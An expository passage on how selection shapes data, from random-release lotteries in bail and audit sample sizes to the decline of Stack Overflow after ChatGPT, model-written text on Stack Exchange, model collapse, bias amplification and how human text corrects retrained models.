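In hiring, an applicant chosen for exploration gains an opportunity. The firm pays for the extra interviews, and some other applicants lose their interview places. Interviewing someone to learn carries little risk because the firm can still reject them afterward. Hiring someone to learn how well they do the job is much riskier, and it is hard to defend where a poor performer could hurt people.

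Release before trial also benefits the person chosen, but a mistake may harm a stranger who never agreed to take part. The rota avoids this objection because it requires no extra releases. However, it makes a defendant's freedom depend partly on who is working that night, an unfairness that courts have good reason to reduce. A court that removed this unfairness might still run a lottery for minor charges. Suppose it detains 2,000 such defendants a year because a model predicts that half of them would miss court, and it releases 2% of them, or 40 people, at random. If the true rate is 20%, about eight would miss court, and very probably no more than 13, compared with the 20 the model predicts. The court would then have strong evidence that it was jailing most of the others needlessly. The same lottery for people accused of serious violence could lead to someone's death, and few judges would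 or should agree to it.

The precision of an estimate from a random sample depends mainly on the number of cases in the sample, not on their share of the total. With 14,000 random audits, an estimate that 25% of returns contain some error has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, whether the country files one million returns or 148 million. But a group that makes up 1% of the sample has only 140 audits, and its margin is about 7 points. For this reason, Elzayn and colleagues combined five years of audits. Small employers and county courts have far fewer cases, so they may need to decide a larger share of them at random or pool their results with others.

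## Language models: questions no longer asked in public, and text written by models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word of a text from an enormous amount of writing, much of it from public websites. Chatbots change what later models learn from those websites. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot has no need to ask in public, so neither the question nor its answer is added to the public record, just as a dispute that settles never becomes a judgment. People also post text that a chatbot wrote, and later models learn from it, including its mistakes, as if a person had written it.

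### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best evidence on missing questions comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions and readers vote on the posts. Early open language models such as Meta's LLaMA learned partly from the archive of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*). PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, gives these totals from the network's own database.

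| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak year) | 2,184,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 |
| 2023 | 789,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,000 |

By September 2026, Stack Overflow was receiving just under 1,000 questions a month, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the number of new questions has probably fallen more steeply than the database shows.

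ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, cannot explain all of this. The site was already shrinking by about 7,000 weekly posts (questions and answers together) each year, and many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and a harsh tone toward beginners. To separate ChatGPT's effect from the existing decline, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The others were for mathematics, at which the free version of ChatGPT was then poor. Their model was

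log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release)

The site effect accounts for the sites' different sizes, and the week effect accounts for holidays and other events that affect all of them. The estimate of β was −0.163, so posts fell by 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%, relative to the comparison sites over the first six months. The effect grew to about 25% by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, a result of borderline statistical significance.

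In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics was markedly lower from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 than in the same months a year earlier. Programming communities on Reddit, a more sociable discussion site, showed no decline, which is evidence against a general loss of interest in discussing programming online.

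These comparisons can't show how much of the decline since then is due to chatbots. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, good models later became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics, so the comparison sites stopped being a fair baseline. Han and colleagues instead extended the pre-ChatGPT trend, and estimate that by November 2025 the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below it. That figure includes the effect of everything else that changed after 2022. But chatbots are the obvious main cause, given that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to surveys summarized in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

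### Harder questions, but fewer of them

If people take their easy questions to a chatbot, the remaining public questions should be harder. Han and colleagues had a language model grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python, the most common programming language on the site. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% when ChatGPT appeared to 54% three years later, while basic questions fell from about a third to 7%. To check the model, the researchers had four people grade 324 questions and compared its grades with theirs on the 124 where all four agreed. The check left out questions on which people disagreed, so the model may be less reliable on borderline cases.

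The number of advanced questions has probably fallen too. Stack Overflow received about 82 questions in 2025 for every 1,000 in 2022. If Python questions fell in the same proportion, about 44 of those 82 would be advanced (54%), down from 150, and five or six would be basic (7%), down from about 335. A developer training a model on the new data would have a more difficult mix of questions, but fewer at every level.

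Other measures of difficulty give weaker results. Across 13 languages, the code in people's questions was only about 5% more complex than the earlier trend predicted. Burtch and colleagues found that questions contained more long words after ChatGPT's release, but word length is a crude measure of difficulty. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost no change in the votes that posts received. But their data cover only the first six months, and a basic question can earn as many votes as an advanced one.

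Questions also shifted from common topics toward rare ones, and Han and colleagues found that basic questions disappeared mainly from the common topics, where chatbots have the most material to learn from. They saw no similar shift between 2019 and 2022. It is less clear that people now ask about newer things. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.3% of questions from people who had mostly answered other people's questions used a topic label created after ChatGPT's release, compared with 1.9% of questions from people who had mostly asked. This compares two groups in the same year, so it can't show a change over time.

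Studies also disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues concluded that newer users were leaving, because the average age of the accounts posting questions rose. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data, posts by first-time posters fell only 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts by people with one to 100 earlier posts fell by more than 20%. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

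The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Burtch and colleagues studied people who asked questions, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users mostly cut back on answers. Kim and colleagues found the same division, with habitual askers asking less and habitual answerers answering less. This doesn't explain why first-time posters declined so little in one study, although someone with an old account may be posting for the first time.

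### When a missing question matters

*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) examines a smaller site in the same network, for programmers who use the Ethereum blockchain. The site received 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025. The study calls the later archive "a filtered sample" because it contains only questions that an AI assistant did not resolve. The drop in questions therefore does not necessarily mean that programmers have fewer problems.

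A filtered sample does less damage here than in the lawsuit example, where a model with no other information estimated plaintiffs' chances from the cases that reached trial. A language model learns what answer goes with a given question, so if basic questions become rare but still get good answers, it can still learn those answers. The problem arises when a kind of question gets no public answers.

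Old subjects are fairly safe, because the archive already has millions of answers about them. But suppose a popular programming library changes in 2026 and 1,000 people run into the same error. They all ask a chatbot, which works out the right fix from the documentation for 700 of them and gives the other 300 a plausible fix that fails. On Stack Overflow, somebody would probably have corrected the bad answer publicly. Without that discussion, the next model may have only the documentation to learn from, as this one did. KIberblick's article calls it an open question whether documentation and code alone can replace the missing discussions.

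### Private conversations as training data

The companies that run chatbots keep many of these conversations, so some of the data still exists. A conversation can include a label if the programmer comes back to say that the fix worked or pastes in a new error message. But a programmer who leaves without replying may have solved the problem or given up. The conversation also lacks contributions from strangers who know the subject better than the programmer or the chatbot.

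Other developers can't learn from these conversations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that this favors whichever company attracts users first, because its product collects private data while reducing the public data available to rivals. Insurers have a similar advantage when they train forecasting tools on their own confidential settlements. None of the studies described here measures how much the companies learn from their users' conversations.

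Stack Overflow disputes the gloomier accounts. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge. This is a fair reply about the existing archive, which OpenAI valued enough to form a partnership with the company in 2024, but it is less convincing about problems that first appeared in 2026. The shift also extends beyond Stack Overflow. *Coding Alone?*, a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, found that the link between developers' output and their participation in public discussion and review has weakened.

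### Chatbot text among the human answers

Five days after ChatGPT was released, Stack Overflow banned answers written by it. Moderators said the answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could not tell how many people ignored the ban. If some chatbot answers went undetected, human posting fell further than they estimated.

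Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, looked for indirect signs of model-written text in 3.8 million answers from 170 other Stack Exchange sites, posted from 2019 to March 2024. Liu tracked how often 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", appeared. By the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend. As a check, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, and none of the lists rose by more than about 7%.

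Compared with ordinary words, the 56 words became about 29% more common on the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, and no more common on the third where they had edited the most. Editors may have removed chatbot phrases, but that can't fully explain the difference, because it also appears among answers that nobody edited. People on the heavily edited sites may have used chatbots less. Liu could not observe who used a chatbot, and a 14% rise in certain words doesn't mean that chatbots wrote 14% of the answers. Some people may have picked up the words from reading chatbot text.

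Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT answer a sample of Stack Overflow questions and compared its answers with the ones people posted. Answers from habitual askers became slightly more like ChatGPT's as soon as it came out, while those from habitual answerers hardly changed. At the same time, the share of habitual askers' answers that questioners accepted fell by 2 percentage points. This fits the moderators' complaint, but the number of habitual askers who answered any questions fell from 7,308 to 3,413, so the change may partly reflect which of them kept answering.

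### How rare content disappears

If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, rare content can disappear by chance. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain fact. A model learns that proportion exactly and writes 1,000 new texts, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 37%. If none does, the next model gives the fact a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. Otherwise, the fact can still disappear in a later round. The chance that it has disappeared is 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

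The models in this example have no bias against the fact. Its average share across runs stays at one in 1,000, because it becomes more common in the few runs where it survives. Common content can also disappear eventually, but it takes much longer.

Shumailov and colleagues called this kind of decline "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church buildings produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The decline came partly from limited samples and partly from errors that each model introduced and the next one learned. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the later models were only slightly worse.

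Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers seldom throw away their old data. In each round of training, they either replaced the old data with generated data or added the generated data to it. In tests with language models trained on short children's stories, and with models of images and molecules, the results got steadily worse when the data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

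They also proved the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent with more variables. Suppose random sampling gives each new batch an error of size v, measured as an average square. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up to v, 2v, 3v and so on without limit. If the batches accumulate, the second is only half of the pool and contributes v/4, the third is a third of it and contributes v/9, and the total never exceeds

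v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6)v ≈ 1.64v

The original texts also stay in the pool, so a fact they mention can become rarer but can't disappear. But an old archive protects only what was already in it, which doesn't include the 2026 changes to the programming library.

### When generated text amplifies a bias

Chance pushes a share up as often as down, but a model can also push it in one direction. Suppose 60% of 1,000 human answers recommend library A and 40% recommend library B. A model that always gives the most likely answer will recommend A every time. If people post 1,000 of its answers, A's share of all answers rises to 80%, and another 1,000 raise it to 87%. A model that recommended A 60% of the time would leave A's share at 60% on average.

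Taori and Hashimoto studied this difference in *Data Feedback Loops* (2023), where a model's outputs were added to the next model's training data. They found that how much a bias grew depended closely on whether the outputs behaved like random samples from the training data. When they did, biases grew less in tests on classifying images, labeling who was doing what in photographs, and generating text. If human answers already favor the worse library, a model that reproduces the mix of answers in its training data will keep favoring that library to the same extent.

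More data would not help with this problem. Training each model on a million texts instead of 1,000 makes a rare fact less likely to be lost, but a model that always recommends A will keep doing so however much data it has.

### Mixing human and generated text

In July 2026, Hardt applied his result about stable signals to language models. The stable signal is the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, which here is human text. He assumes unlimited data and models that write exactly in the proportions they have learned, so rare content can't vanish by chance and a bias can't grow the way Taori and Hashimoto describe. The remaining question is whether retraining removes an error that the first model already has.

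Let P* be the probabilities of each possible next word in human writing, given the text so far, and let Pₜ be the model's probabilities after t rounds. If a share λ of the new training text comes from the latest model and the rest from people, then

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

and therefore

Pₜ − P* = λᵗ(P₀ − P*)

Each round multiplies the error by λ. Suppose people would recommend library A 60% of the time and the first model recommends it 90% of the time, an error of 30 points. If 90% of each round's text is generated (λ = 0.9), the error falls to about 14 points after seven rounds and 3 points after 22. A small share of human text is therefore enough to correct the model eventually, but if all the text is generated (λ = 1), the error never changes.

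The human share can shrink toward zero, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If it is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the error remains after nine rounds and the error eventually disappears. If it halves every round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, about 29% of the error remains forever. Hardt's condition is that the running total of the human shares grows without limit.

Accumulating data hurts the developer here. The table is based on the assumptions that the first pool and each later addition are the same size, and that the first model's error comes from errors in the first pool.

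| Training data | Error left after 10 rounds | Rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest text, 10% of it human | 35% | 7 |
| All text so far, with 10% of each addition human | 81% | about 1,500 |
| Only text from the latest model | 100% | never |

A pool that keeps everything also keeps the old errors, and each batch of human text becomes a smaller share of it. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests, the first pool was real data, so there was good reason to keep it. Ideally, a developer would keep the human text and discard the generated text, but that requires telling them apart. If a developer believes that 10% of each round's text is human, but chatbots wrote half of that, the true share is 5%. A developer who trains on only the newest text then needs 14 rounds instead of seven to halve the error.

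Common support matters here too, and it can fail when people get their answers in private. If nobody posts a human answer about the changed library, λ is 1 for that question, even if people write most of the other text. More human writing about history or cooking would not correct the chatbot's advice about the library.

For some programming questions, a company can replace the missing human answer by running the suggested code to see whether it works. This would catch fixes that fail, but it would not show that the programmer should have used a different library, which someone on Stack Overflow might have pointed out.
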